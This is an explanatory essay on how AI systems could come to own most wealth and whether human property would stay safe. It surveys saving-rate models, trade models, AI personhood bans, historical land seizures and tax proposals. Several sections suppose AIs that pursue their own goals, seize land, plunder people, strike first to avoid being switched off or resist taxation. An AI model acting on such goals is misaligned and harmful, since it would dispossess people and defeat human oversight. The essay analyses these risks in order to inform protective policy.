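A simple calculation shows both how AIs could come to own nearly everything and when Salib's reply holds. Suppose all wealth earns 10 per cent a year, and humans start with 99 per cent of it. Each year humans spend an amount equal to 7 per cent of their wealth, and AIs spend 2 per cent of theirs. Human wealth then grows by 3 per cent a year and AI wealth by 8 per cent. With continuous growth, the ratio of human to AI wealth after t years is

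99 × e^(−0.05t)

| Years | Humans' share of all wealth | Humans' wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 89% | 4.5 times |
| 100 | 40% | 20 times |
| 150 | 5% | 90 times |
| 200 | 0.45% | 403 times |

Nobody steals anything in this example, and AIs are no better than humans at investing. AIs still overtake humans in year 92, though for the first fifty years humans could easily believe their position was safe.

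The gap in spending matters more than the starting shares. If AIs began with 0.1 per cent of all wealth instead of 1 per cent, they would reach any given share only 46 years later. But if humans cut their spending from 7 to 3 per cent of their wealth, they would still own 93 per cent of all wealth after 200 years. The calculation ignores wages and taxes. If AIs also earned and saved wages, they would overtake humans sooner.

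This could happen even if AIs were not thrifty by nature. As with the two families who saved at different rates, the thriftiest AIs would come to own most AI-owned property. Suppose that, among humans, 1 per cent of wealth initially belonged to people who also spent only 2 per cent a year. After 200 years, humans would still own about half of everything, but nearly all of that would belong to this thrifty group's descendants. All other humans would own about 0.2 per cent of the total.

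#### Clothes and land

A shrinking share of wealth doesn't harm people when they buy goods that firms can keep making more of. Competition keeps prices near the cost of production, so if costs stay the same, people with 403 times as much wealth can buy about 403 times as many shirts, even if AIs could buy far more.

Nobody can make more land, so its price depends on what the richest bidders will pay. Total wealth grows about 89,000-fold over the 200 years. If land remains the same fraction of all wealth, its price rises by the same factor. A family that could have bought 100 hectares at the start can afford less than half a hectare at the end, even though its own wealth has grown 403-fold. Food would also become more expensive unless people found ways to grow it in much less space.

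Energy falls somewhere in between, because its supply can grow and AIs might get some from space. But if growth reached the limits of the sunlight and land available on Earth, the richest bidders would set the price of energy too.

Families who already own land are safe only if they keep it. By the end of the period, total wealth and the price of land are both growing by about 8 per cent a year. If land returns 10 per cent a year in total, like other assets, rent is only about 2 per cent of its value. A landowner who spends 7 per cent of her wealth each year must therefore sell about 5 per cent of her land every year. Each sale is voluntary, and she gets richer throughout, but her descendants end up with almost no land. A family that lived on the rent alone could keep all of its land.

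So Salib's comparison with South Korea is reasonable for most manufactured goods. It is less reassuring about land, because South Koreans don't have to outbid Americans for somewhere to live.

### Could superintelligence be useless to humans?

The wealth calculation leaves out trade between humans and AIs. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) model that trade in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* and find that the most capable AIs might bring humans no benefit.

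In their model, each human or AI holds some money and in every period spends fixed fractions of it on its own products and on other sellers' products. The total amount of money never changes. A dollar spent on a particular seller's products always gives the buyer the same benefit. Each agent tries to maximise its average benefit in the very long run, so it has to consider whether the money it spends will come back to it.

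With two agents, A and B, the long-run benefit to A is

q × (p × b + (1 − p) × a) / (p + q)

where p is the fraction of its money that A spends on B's products, and q is the fraction that B spends on A's. A dollar gives A a benefit of a when spent on its own products and b when spent on B's.

Suppose B spends everything on A's products, so q is 1. If A spends everything on B's products, each holds half the money and A's benefit is b/2. If A buys nothing from B, A eventually holds all the money and its benefit is a. Buying from B is therefore worthwhile for A only if b is at least twice a. Cai and colleagues prove that the two sides trade only if this condition holds for both. Even then, not trading remains an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

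The pessimistic result comes from an economy with two powerful AIs and two humans. Cai and colleagues assume that a dollar spent on any AI's products gives every buyer more benefit than a dollar spent on any human's. The AIs therefore never buy from humans. If a human buys from an AI, her money never returns, and in the long run she has none left. So in every equilibrium humans trade only with each other or supply themselves, no matter how good the AIs' products are.

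An example with three agents shows how strong this effect is. One seller's products give a buyer 9.8 units of benefit per dollar, and another's give only 1. The buyer still does best by spending all its money with the second seller, because that seller spends half its money on the buyer's products, while the first spends only 1 per cent.

#### How far does the result carry?

The result relies on several simplifications. Cai and colleagues list three changes for future work, each of which could change the conclusion: separate kinds of product, a growing supply of money, and buyers who care more about the near future.

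The model treats everything a seller offers as one product, so it excludes the gains humans could make by specialising, as England did in Ricardo's example.

It also leaves out price changes. If the AIs accumulated money, humans would have less to spend and would probably cut their prices. Eventually, humans might charge less than AIs for at least some products, and the AIs would start buying from them. People might not earn enough to live on at these lower prices, as in the paperclip example, but they would get some benefit from the AIs.

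The assumption about the distant future also matters. A sick person with savings would buy a cure even if the seller never bought anything from her, but the model gives no weight to this benefit because it lasts only until her money runs out.

Even if all these objections are right, people can't keep buying from AIs indefinitely without an income, and AIs won't provide that income unless people have something the AIs want. A landowner could rent her land to an AI and spend the rent on its products, but someone who could offer only labour that AIs didn't want would earn nothing from them.

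In another respect, the model may be too optimistic. It includes no land or energy, so humans who trade only with each other are as well off as they were before AIs existed. If land were scarce, they could lose the fields and buildings they had been using.

### What does the law allow?

As of October 2026, no country appears to recognise an AI as the owner of property. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons", but the European Commission did not propose a law to create that status. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (Alexander and Caviola, 2026) explains that AI systems in the United States lack legal personhood, the status that would let them hold rights and bear duties.

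Four American states have banned AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. The bans have little immediate effect, because AIs were not legal persons there anyway. Alexander and Caviola think the bans' main effect is to stop judges from recognising AIs as persons in future.

Utah's ban is especially broad. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars any government body from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI. The definition of legal personhood in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* includes the rights of persons other than individuals, so Utah can't give an AI the kind of legal status a company has. This rules out Salib and Goldstein's proposal there unless the legislature changes the law.

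Eight other states have considered similar bills, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026)). The bill did not become law, and in June its sponsor said he would look for ways to bring back some of his ideas (HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026)).

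Fear of AIs growing rich doesn't seem to have been a main motive for these bills. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* lists the motives as religious belief, child safety, holding humans responsible for harm AI causes, and opposition to legal rights for nature. The Idaho legislator who introduced the first ban warned of trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots, according to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026).

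#### Companies and trusts

An AI might control property without owning any by managing a company, which is a legal person and owns assets in its own name. Alexander and Caviola note that the state bans don't address whether AIs may run companies, so it might be possible to set up such a company. Idaho's ban also leaves the legal status of existing companies unchanged (Idaho Pressbooks' *Idaho Legislation*).

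Company law creates some obstacles. Delaware, where most of the largest American companies are registered, requires the directors of a corporation to be human, though they can follow an AI's advice every time. Limited liability companies have more flexible rules. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could create one, write an agreement that puts software in charge, and then leave, so that the company had no human members. But many states dissolve a company that stays without members for too long, and courts don't seem to have tested Bayern's idea.

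An AI could also control property through a trust, with a human or company holding the assets as trustee and the trust document telling the trustee to follow the AI's decisions. An Ohio bill would block some of these arrangements by barring AIs from managing bank accounts or serving as company executives, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*.

If an AI manages an ordinary company, the human shareholders still own it. They can sell their shares or replace the management, and the company's profits count as human income. But a trust that existed only to grow, with no human entitled to its income, would have the same effect as the thrifty AIs in the wealth calculation if it reinvested nearly everything it earned. A state could therefore enforce its ban on AI personhood perfectly while AI-run trusts bought up its land.

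## Would human property be respected?

Human property would probably be safe as long as the powerful would lose more than they gained by taking it. While people do most of the world's work, anyone who robs them also loses what they would have gone on to produce. If machines did the work, that reason for restraint would disappear. The safety of human property would then depend on how hard it was to seize, and on how much AIs and their owners needed property law for themselves.

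### What protects an owner

A shopkeeper rarely has to defend her shop in person. If someone occupies it, she goes to court, and if he ignores the ruling, the police remove him. This protects her from a rich offender only if the state is stronger than he is.

Self-interest also protects owners. A supermarket that could cheat a farmer out of one harvest usually pays him because it wants next year's harvest too. A landowner who wants her neighbour's field has reason to oppose a law that would let her take it, because someone stronger could use the same law against her.

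Put together, the strong respect the property of the weak when continued trade and the rule itself are worth more to them than seizure, net of its cost:

future trade + value of the rule > value of the property − cost of seizing it

Suppose a field is worth 100 to a powerful neighbour, who would have to spend 30 to seize it, for a net gain of 70. Seizing it would also lose him 50 from future dealings with the owner and 40 from weakening the rule that protects his own estates. He leaves her alone because he would lose 90 to gain 70. If a machine then makes her work worthless to him, he would lose only 40, so he takes the field even though her legal title hasn't changed.

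### Why a superintelligence might hold back

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) asks how a superintelligent AI that cared nothing for people would treat their property. In his example, the AI wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. If governments can punish theft, and are better off punishing it than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish, and asks whether anything else would restrain it.

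One possibility is competition. Suppose several equally strong AIs each rule an area, and people can move their zinc production from one area to another. The local AI can take everything this year, but people will then leave and it will collect little afterwards. Or it can take a moderate amount every year, which Thompson calls skimming, and keep them. Let S be the haul from taking everything, T the yearly skim, and s what it could still collect each year after people had left. Let δ be how much the AI values a unit of zinc next year compared with one now, so that a patient AI has a δ close to 1. It skims if

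δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1, δ must be at least 6/9, or about 0.67. An AI therefore respects human property if it values next year's zinc at least two thirds as much as this year's.

This protection fails if the AIs collude, or if the rival would take just as much. It also works much better for property that owners can take to another ruler, such as a programmer's skills and laptop, than for property they can't move, such as a farmer's field.

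If a single AI rules everywhere, nobody can leave. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that a ruler who expects to tax the same people for years does better to leave them enough to keep producing. The same inequality applies, except that s is now low because people who expect to lose everything stop working hard. Thompson thinks an AI would probably be patient, since it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. It might also commit to a fixed tax rate to encourage people to invest. Some safety researchers favour designing AIs to care only about the near future, as a way to stop them seeking power. Thompson warns against this because a powerful AI of that kind would have more reason to plunder.

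In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it gains nothing by leaving people able to produce. He borrows the solution from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. An AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so people mine only what they need for themselves, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. If the zinc would be worth 10 on delivery and the AI could get 8 by ignoring people and doing something else, it will pay as long as it values later delivery at 80 per cent or more of immediate delivery. If people took the payment and mined nothing, the AI would seize what little they had, so they do better to mine the zinc as promised.

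Thompson concludes that an AI would plunder people completely only if they could neither punish it nor leave, and if it were impatient. This counters the idea that a strong and indifferent AI must ruin everyone, but it is a result about plunder more than property. An AI that skims or taxes still takes without paying, and it leaves people only enough to keep them working. Thompson accepts that slavery fits his model, with a patient owner providing food, healthcare and education to the extent that they raise output. People in that position survive, but they don't own anything in the sense that the optimistic argument needs.

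### When human output hardly matters

Each of these restraints also depends on the AI wanting what people produce. Thompson relies on comparative advantage to argue that it would, but comparative advantage didn't help the man who made staples, because he used up material that an AI could use better.

The same thing happens to the miners if land is scarce. Suppose they mine 10 units of zinc a year, and the AI could mine 50 from the same land. Suppose also that δ is 0.95, which means the AI is fairly patient. This example leaves out the cost of seizure for now.

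| What the AI does | Zinc in the first year | Zinc in each later year | Total value today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes the miners | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| Takes all their zinc but leaves them the land | 10 | 1 | 29 |
| Takes the land and mines it | 50 | 50 | 1,000 |

Thompson's model compares the first two rows, where patience protects the miners, but patience doesn't protect them against the third. There, the AI collects more after a seizure than it would from the tax, so under his inequality no value of δ below 1 makes it hold back. Patience makes things worse, because a patient AI will spend more now for later gains. Taking the land brings in 46 more a year than taxing it, which justifies spending up to 920 on the seizure when δ is 0.95, and up to 4,600 when it is 0.99.

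People can't protect their property by threatening to stop producing if the AI doesn't need what they produce. Thompson thinks an AI that relies on no human inputs would have little reason to steal, and that people might pay it to limit the damage it did to them, for instance through pollution. This argument seems incomplete, because an AI that doesn't need human labour could still want land and energy, and it isn't clear what people could pay with that it couldn't simply take.

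Medieval England provides a rough example of a ruler losing interest in his subjects' output. For much of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, English kings protected Jewish moneylenders and taxed them heavily. By the 1280s, those taxes and a 1275 ban on lending at interest had left the Jewish community too poor to yield much revenue. In 1290, Edward I expelled all Jews from England and seized their houses and the debts people owed them. Religious hostility clearly mattered too, so lost revenue wasn't the only cause, but a century of royal protection did not secure their property once they had little left to tax.

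### Outmatched species and peoples

Sceptics often point to other species. *Homo erectus* is extinct, and chimpanzees survive in shrinking habitats and zoos, even though most humans like them. Optimists reply that neither species had courts or contracts, whereas people already own shares and could hire loyal AIs to manage them. They are right that chimpanzees never had a place in the legal system humans use among themselves, but their argument requires the hired AIs to stay loyal and all the other AIs to keep using a system in which human shares have value.

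In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi gives a closer comparison, the displacement of hunter-gatherers by farmers. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. The hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, so hardly anyone would have chosen this outcome. Assadi thinks competition produced it without anyone choosing it.

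Competition could also ruin human landowners, even if most AIs left them alone, because the few that took land would grow faster than the rest. Assadi names three things that could in principle stop this pressure: a world government, strong agreements between rivals, or technology that makes territory much easier to defend than to attack. Competition saves people in Thompson's model but ruined them in Assadi's history. The reason seems to be that the rivals in Thompson's model want the people themselves, while those in Assadi's history wanted the land they lived on.

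#### Treaties that failed

Unlike hunter-gatherers, the Cherokee had formal title to their land, guaranteed by treaties with the United States. They also had a written constitution and good lawyers. After prospectors found gold on Cherokee land in the late 1820s, Georgia claimed the territory and gave it away by lottery. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force there. Georgia kept taking the land, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop it. In 1835 a small faction signed the land away against the wishes of the Cherokee government, and the Senate ratified the treaty. In 1838 soldiers forced out most of the remaining Cherokee, some 16,000 people, and thousands died.

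Native Americans later lost land in a more orderly way. From 1887 Congress divided many reservations into family plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Many families then sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. When the Kiowa leader Lone Wolf objected that his people had not given the consent their treaty required, the Supreme Court held in 1903 that Congress could override the treaty. Native American landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934.

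The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney argued in 1994 that settlers mostly bought Native land while fighting for it was expensive, and took more by force once a standing army shifted that expense to taxpayers. This fits the condition above quite well. Fear of setting a precedent seems to have restrained settlers very little, because American judges had treated Native ownership as a lesser kind of right since 1823, so settlers could take the land without putting their own titles at risk.

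AIs, or the people who own them, could also change the rules legally, for example by taxing land. In the economy with land, rents rose 501-fold, so a plot that used to rent for 5 a year would rent for about 2,500. If the tax were half the rent, a family that owned a home on that plot would owe about 1,250 a year. They would probably have to sell, though they would still get a good price. If the tax took nearly all the rent, the plot would sell for almost nothing, and they would lose the land's value as well as their home. Whether such a tax hurts people in general depends on who receives the money.

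#### Three chiefs who kept their land

In 1895 the British government was preparing to hand much of what is now Botswana to Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company, which had recently conquered large territories to the north-east. Three chiefs, Khama, Sebele and Bathoen, travelled to Britain to object. They toured the country with the help of missionaries and won a good deal of public support. The government agreed to keep most of their land under its own protection, in exchange for a strip for Rhodes to build a railway. A few weeks later Rhodes's associates launched a failed raid on the Transvaal, which discredited the company and made a second attempt to take over the land much less likely.

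The chiefs could appeal to a power stronger than the company, and to voters who had nothing to gain from the seizure. They were also lucky that their land looked nearly worthless. Geologists found rich diamond deposits there in 1967, a year after Botswana became independent. People facing AIs might also find a stronger protector, perhaps other AIs, but they couldn't count on anyone overlooking the value of their land.

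### Would states still protect people they didn't need?

Most people rely on a government to protect their property, and that government may lose interest in them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) compare AI to oil. States that live on oil revenue often serve their citizens badly, since they can fund themselves without an educated and productive population. On this account, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten their rulers' power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason.

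*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a similar argument about the economy, culture and the state together. It distinguishes deliberate controls, such as voting and boycotts, from the less visible influence people have because these systems need them. States have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which encouraged rulers to provide schools and extend political rights. Even governments that seized property and murdered their own people eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet basic human needs. A state that relied on AI labour and taxed AI profits might not face that limit.

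Humans could lose wealth or influence without anyone stealing their property. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder scenario in which people stay rich but gradually lose their say in what the economy is for, and a severe one in which AIs outbid people for land and energy until humans struggle to meet basic needs. People could try to stop this by voting, but companies would use their growing wealth to influence both governments and public opinion. The paper proposes ways to slow the process but says nobody has a convincing plan to stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, says they all assume that AI will keep advancing without interruption.

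#### What oil states show

Oil states vary more than the comparison suggests. Drago's earlier essay, also called *The Intelligence Curse*, quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had natural resource revenue of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

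Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to how threatened the rulers felt. Oman's sultan had faced a serious rebellion until the mid-1970s, and he spent on the population partly to prevent another. This supports the view that rulers can have reasons to protect people whose work they don't need. But this particular reason would disappear if AI also replaced soldiers and police, because rulers would no longer fear a revolt. Drago and Laine point out that the commanders of an AI army wouldn't need large numbers of people to follow their orders. But such an army might also be easier to restrict, since its permissions could be written into code, and they aren't sure whether coups would become easier or harder overall.

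Norway is their best case. It spreads the benefits of its oil widely, but it was a democracy long before it found the oil in 1969, so its citizens could already vote on what to do with the money. Norwegians also still work and pay taxes, so Norway is an incomplete test of what happens when a state needs nothing from its people.

Retired people in rich countries offer a partial test of whether property is safe when its owners no longer work. Many of them own a great deal, and younger people don't vote to confiscate their houses. Younger people expect to retire themselves, they often love someone who has retired, and confiscation would be hard to organise. Only the last of these reasons would apply to AIs, which won't grow old and don't have human parents, and AIs might be better at organising than people are. Retired people also vote in large numbers, and voting would protect humans too for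 as long as governments honoured elections.

None of this is close to being tested yet. Drago suggests watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5 per cent in the United States. Even in Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030, workers would still receive 45 per cent of American income, so the government would still have strong reasons to keep them healthy and employed.

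#### Owners' fear of precedent

AIs and their owners would also need secure property among themselves, and an attack on human owners might put that at risk. In the example of two centuries of saving, humans ended up with 0.45 per cent of all wealth and AIs owned the rest. Suppose that confiscating the human share carried a 1 per cent chance of a wider conflict in which AIs destroyed half of their own property. The expected loss would be about 0.5 per cent of all wealth, slightly more than the whole gain, so confiscation wouldn't be worth the risk even if humans had nothing to sell and no way to fight back.

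At the 100-year mark, when humans still owned 40 per cent of all wealth, AIs would gain that 40 per cent by taking human property, while the same risk would cost them about 0.3 per cent. The fear of precedent therefore protects a small human share much better than a large one, and people may be in most danger while they still own a lot but can no longer defend it.

This protection also depends on AIs seeing an attack on human property as an attack on property in general. American settlers didn't see taking Native American land that way, and AIs could write a rule that allowed taking property only from humans. That might be harder if humans and AIs held shares in the same companies and used the same courts and land registries, because an exception for human owners would disrupt contracts that AIs relied on too.

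Historical evidence is somewhat encouraging for people who already own property. Drago and Laine cite *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality which found that large fortunes have rarely shrunk relative to everyone else's except through total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. They take this as bad news because it suggests that governments won't redistribute the gains from AI. It also suggests that property tends to survive as long as peace lasts, though people who own nothing would need a different kind of protection.

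## Which ownership rules and taxes would protect people?

A tax on land and natural resources, paid out in equal shares, would probably do the most for people who own nothing. It raises more money as demand from machines pushes up resource prices, and it doesn't discourage production. But it doesn't change who owns the machines, so many proposals would give the public a claim on AI companies or tax income from AI. By late 2026 politicians and AI companies had put forward several such plans, but none appears to have become law.

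### A charge for using up the future

*Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* ends by proposing to declare the future a commons that belongs to all of humanity. An AI that wanted to use up some of it would have to pay in ordinary money. The proposal responds to the worry that an AI might send self-copying probes across the galaxy and take everything before humans can claim any of it.

A commons charge would make the first AI to reach a mineral-rich asteroid pay for minerals it would otherwise get for free. The AI would have to earn the money first, and its payments would give people an income even if nobody wanted their labour. The charge would also return some of the money people spend on AIs, which never came back to them in Cai and colleagues' model.

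The essay doesn't explain who would set the price or collect the money. An auction could set the price, since rival AIs would bid up to what a deposit was worth to them. Collection looks harder, because nobody could easily enforce payment once a probe had left the solar system. A government would probably have to demand payment before launch, while it could still stop the probe.

The essay compares its charge to a land value tax, which is a yearly tax on what a plot would rent for with no buildings on it. A land tax charges for occupying land, which will still be there afterwards, but the commons charge would also cover things that an AI destroys or carries off. In that respect it's closer to the royalties that many governments collect on oil.

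### Why taxing land doesn't shrink the supply

Suppose farmers will pay up to 100 a year to rent a field, and the government introduces a yearly tax of 60 on it. The owner can't raise the rent, because the farmers already pay as much as the field is worth to them. If he leaves the field empty, he still owes the 60. So he rents it out as before and keeps 40, and the tax doesn't reduce the amount of land.

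A tax on machines, by contrast, discourages savers from funding new ones. If a machine costs 1,000 and earns 100 a year after wear and tear, savers who want a 10 per cent return will pay for it. A tax of 60 a year cuts their return to 4 per cent, so they don't pay for another.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply the same reasoning to radio frequencies, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits and datasets that nobody can recreate. They warn that the supply of some of these only looks fixed. Companies find new deposits by spending money on exploration, which a heavy tax would discourage. Governments also use such taxes much less than theory recommends, partly because it is hard to separate the value of a site from the value of what is built on it.

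In the land example, rents rose to 5,012 while workers' total pay fell by 30. If the economy has 100 people and all of them work, each loses 0.3 in wages. An equal share of the rent would give each person 50, or 167 times the loss. Taxing a tenth of the rent and sharing the revenue equally would still give each person 17 times the loss. In the harsher version, where wages nearly vanish and rent reaches 982, an equal share of all the rent would be about 16 times the lost pay.

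An equal share of rent also protects people against rising land prices. Someone who receives a hundredth of all rent can always rent a hundredth of the land, however expensive it gets. If she received only enough to replace her old wage, rising rents would still price her out of her home. The last section described a family that would owe 1,250 a year in land tax on its home. If the government shares out the revenue equally, that family gets back what it pays if its plot has an average value, and more than it pays if its plot is cheaper.

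People who have just bought land have the best reason to object. A plot that rents for 5 a year costs about 100 when investors want a 5 per cent return. A permanent tax of 4 a year leaves the owner 1, so the price drops to 20. Someone who put her savings into the plot last year loses four fifths of them, while the seller loses nothing. A government could avoid most of this loss by taxing only increases in rent from now on. In the land example that would barely reduce the revenue, since 5,002 of the 5,012 is new.

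But in the first version of that example, the owners of AIs and other machines received about 45,000 in total, nine times as much as the landowners, and a land tax would take none of it.

### Cash, services or shares?

Proposals for sharing income from machines differ mainly in how much control they give people over the machines. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare what a government might hand out, leaving aside how it raises the money.

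| What people receive | Control over capital | If an AI company moves abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Cash (universal basic income) | They vote for politicians who tax and regulate companies | The government may lose the revenue |
| Free services, including food and housing | The same as with cash | The same as with cash |
| Dividends from a public wealth fund | The government votes as a shareholder | The dividends continue |
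| Their own shares (universal basic capital) | They vote as shareholders themselves | The dividends continue |

A public fund can also pay for services. Fortune (2026) reports that Alaska's fund sends residents cash, Norway's supports public services, and those in Texas and New Mexico mainly pay for education.

Control matters because a government may stop paying people it no longer needs. Workers could once strike for the vote, but people living on cash payments would have nothing to withhold. Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since almost every developed country already supports many people whose labour employers don't value much. But they understand why someone would want a stronger guarantee.

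However, someone who wanted that guarantee could buy shares with the cash. The case for giving out shares directly therefore needs another reason, and Trammell and Ho offer several. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread ownership may also protect people other than the owners, if it stops a few rich people from dominating politics. A large fund can also invest in private companies that aren't open to small savers, and can vote its shares as a block.

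To show how far control could go, Trammell and Ho imagine giving each citizen some machinery with a kill switch, so that people could shut down production much as strikers do. They acknowledge immense risks if this were done badly. Salib and Goldstein's argument suggests another risk, that an AI expecting people to switch it off has a reason to attack first.

More control over companies doesn't necessarily help with expensive land. If rents rise 501-fold, a modest dividend may not be enough for a person to keep her home, but a right to free housing would let her stay because the government bears the cost. Free services may therefore protect people better than cash against rising rents, though they get little attention in this debate.

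#### Selling and borrowing

Giving people shares protects them only while they keep the shares. Many Native American families, for example, sold the plots of land that Congress had assigned them. A ban on selling the shares would prevent similar losses, but it would also have to ban borrowing against them, because a lender could seize the shares if the borrower defaulted. American law already stops people from borrowing against their Social Security pensions.

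A ban on selling shares has drawbacks. A sick person could not sell theirs to pay for treatment, and everyone could be left holding shares in a company that fails. Letting people swap their shares for a broad index fund, but not cash out, would reduce the risk of holding a single company. People born later would also need grants of shares, or they would depend on their parents.

Public funds don't have that problem, but they can shrink relative to private fortunes if they pay out too much. Suppose a fund starts with half of all AI capital, which earns 10 per cent a year. The fund pays out half of that return and grows by 5 per cent a year, while private owners spend little, so their capital grows by 8 per cent. After 50 years the fund's payments are about 11 times as large as at the start, yet it owns only a fifth of the capital. People would be richer, but would have much less say in how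 companies used their machines.

### Taxing spending when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood expect taxation to change in two stages. In stage 1 machines replace most labour, but humans own the machines and spend what they earn, so governments that rely on wage taxes lose revenue. The most that a wage tax can raise, as a fraction of output, is

s / (1 + εs)

where s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people's hours of work respond to pay. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of output, the maximum is 46 per cent of output. Taxes of every kind now raise about 25 per cent of output in the United States. Once the labour share fell below about 29 per cent, no tax on wages could raise that much, and even at that point the rate would have to be almost 88 per cent. Output might have grown enough by then for the revenue to be larger than today's in absolute terms, but the pressure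 to redistribute would probably have grown as well.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax what people buy. With a 25 per cent tax on all goods and services, someone with 100 to spend can buy 80 worth, whether the money came from wages, dividends or old savings. This has the same effect on them as a 20 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 20 per cent tax on existing wealth. It also leaves their return on saving unchanged. If they invest the 100 at 10 per cent, they can buy 88 worth next year, which is the same 10 per cent gain they would get with no tax. A yearly tax on investment income would reduce that return and so discourage saving.

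In Korinek and Lockwood's model, when labour no longer matters, a high enough consumption tax, with the revenue paid back in equal amounts, brings everyone's spending close to equal without slowing investment. They don't take this limiting case literally, because people would evade very high taxes or produce more at home. If evasion limits how high the consumption tax can go and wealth is very unequal, they would add some tax on capital income. For comparison, replacing all current American taxes with a consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 per cent.

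This distinction helps sort proposals to tax robots and AI. A tax on the chatbot subscriptions or tokens that households buy is a consumption tax. The same tax on a hospital's AI system, or on the chips that run it, makes production more expensive and discourages investment. Korinek and Lockwood would mostly delay taxes on robots and computing hardware until stage 2.

One argument for taxing robots earlier is that it could steer inventors towards technology that makes workers more productive, as Korinek and Stiglitz propose in 2025 work discussed by Korinek and Lockwood. This would address Acemoglu's concern that extra capital encourages firms to automate. Such taxes stop helping once labour has lost most of its value, though governments could still encourage inventions that make food, housing and other necessities cheaper.

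Under a consumption tax, an owner who reinvests all her profits pays nothing until she or her heirs spend the money, and an AI-run trust that only buys more machines might never pay.

### Harvesting AI capital

Stage 2 begins when AI systems use a growing share of the economy's output in ways that don't benefit people. This could happen because AIs pursue their own goals, or because a few owners already have everything they want and let their companies reinvest the rest.

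Korinek and Lockwood model an AI that owns all capital. Each year it uses part of its resources for its own ends, which the government can't tax. The government takes a fraction τ of what remains and gives it to people, and the rest becomes next year's capital. If the economy starts with K units of capital, which would grow by a factor of G each year without the tax, people receive

τGK × [(1 − τ)G]^t

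in year t. A higher τ means a larger payment now and slower growth in every later payment, like cutting more wood from a forest that is still growing.

The best rate depends on how much people care about the future. Let β be the value they place on welfare next year compared with welfare now. Suppose also that a 1 per cent rise in consumption adds the same amount to welfare however rich people are. The gain from raising τ slightly then equals the loss from slower growth when

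1/τ = β / [(1 − β)(1 − τ)]

and solving this gives τ = 1 − β. Economists often set β at about 0.96, so the best rate is 4 per cent. In this version it makes no difference how fast the capital grows or what the AI wants.

The tax falls on the whole stock of capital and not only on profits. If 1,000 units would grow by 20 per cent, to 1,200, the tax takes 48 of the 200 added that year. If they would grow by only 5 per cent, it takes 42 of the 50. With growth of 20 per cent before tax, different rates would give people these amounts:

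| Tax rate | Payment in the first year | Payment 50 years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 66,000 |
| 4% | 48 | 57,000 |
| 11% | 132 | 3,500 |
| 20% | 240 | 31 |

At 20 per cent, the government takes more than the capital's growth, so the capital shrinks. At 1 per cent, people get less for the first 45 years than they would at 4 per cent.

#### What the 4 per cent depends on

The best tax rate depends on how much people dislike uneven incomes over time. If they would rather not live modestly to make much richer descendants richer still, they should take more now. With a common estimate of that preference and 20 per cent growth, Korinek and Lockwood find a best rate of about 11 per cent. Their formula gives about 31 per cent if capital would double every year, so very rapid growth could justify a tax far above their headline figure.

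It also assumes that the AI keeps paying. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that it stops for good. People should then value next year's payment at 0.96 × 0.95, or about 0.91, of this year's, and the best tax rate rises to about 9 per cent. If human property is as insecure as pessimists fear, there is a case for taking more while people still can, though a higher tax might provoke the AI to resist.

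The AI in the model also doesn't respond to the tax by hiding its capital, moving it or spending more on itself. Korinek and Lockwood think corporate tax could be a starting point for collecting the money, because it already applies to non-human legal entities. It would need changing, since its deductions for worn-out equipment and interest roughly exempt an ordinary return on investment. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax returns above that level, such as monopoly profits, at up to nearly 100 per cent wherever a government can identify them.

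Even a modest tax on AI wealth would considerably slow the transfer of wealth to AIs. In the example of two centuries of saving, an annual tax of 4 per cent would delay when AIs overtook humans from year 92 to about year 460, even if people spent all the proceeds.

### Limits on AI owners and work reserved for humans

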